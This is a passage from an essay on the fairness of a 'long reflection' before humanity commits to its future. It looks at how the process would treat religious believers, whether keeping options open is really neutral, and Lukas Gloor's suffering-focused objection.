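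A long reflection could treat such people fairly if nobody had to take part. The carpenter could tend his trees and ignore the debate. The ban on settling other worlds would be a heavier burden for a different church that believed God had commanded it to settle them. But the ban would apply equally to a mining company, and it would not be imposed because the church's belief was false.

Reflection would become unfair if people had to do it to have a say, because believers would then have to risk their faith to keep their vote. Something like this could happen without a formal rule. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but Wei Dai points out in a comment under his essay that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. A committee of philosophers deciding this would probably favour people who argue like philosophers. The carpenter should have the same vote at the end as the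 philosophers do, whether or not he has read their papers.

Believers could also abuse this protection. MacAskill expects future technology to let people shut out opposing ideas completely, or even alter their own minds so that they never consider them. An adult might be entitled to do this to himself, but if he did it to his children, he would be making an irreversible choice for them during a period meant to prevent such choices.

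### Whether keeping options open is neutral

Keeping options open suits some people much better than others, even though it looks neutral because everyone can still hope to win the argument later. Someone who wants humanity to stay on Earth for ever gets what she wants throughout the reflection, while someone who wants it to fill the galaxy gets nothing until the end. MacAskill's list of useful conditions also favours some goals over others. Abundance and advanced technology help with most goals, but not with the goal of a church that wants its members to live simply.

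Lukas Gloor raises a more serious problem in a 2018 article that MichaelA excerpts. Some people think that preventing terrible suffering matters far more than creating happy lives. Others argue that these people should still prioritize human survival, because wiser descendants could decide not to spread through space if that turned out to be best. Gloor replies that this option is valuable mainly if careful and compassionate people control the future, in which case most of the terrible outcomes would not have happened anyway. The worst suffering is more likely to come from futures in which nobody reflects and events pass a point of no return. People who prioritize preventing suffering may want to work on preventing those futures now, since the option to decide later is little use to them once events have passed that point.

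Some options should also be closed. A constitution that permanently forbids slavery, including the slavery of any artificial people who can suffer, is better because it rules out those futures. So the organizers of a long reflection would have to make moral judgements at the start about which futures to rule out immediately, and which people could wait without serious harm for the remaining decisions.
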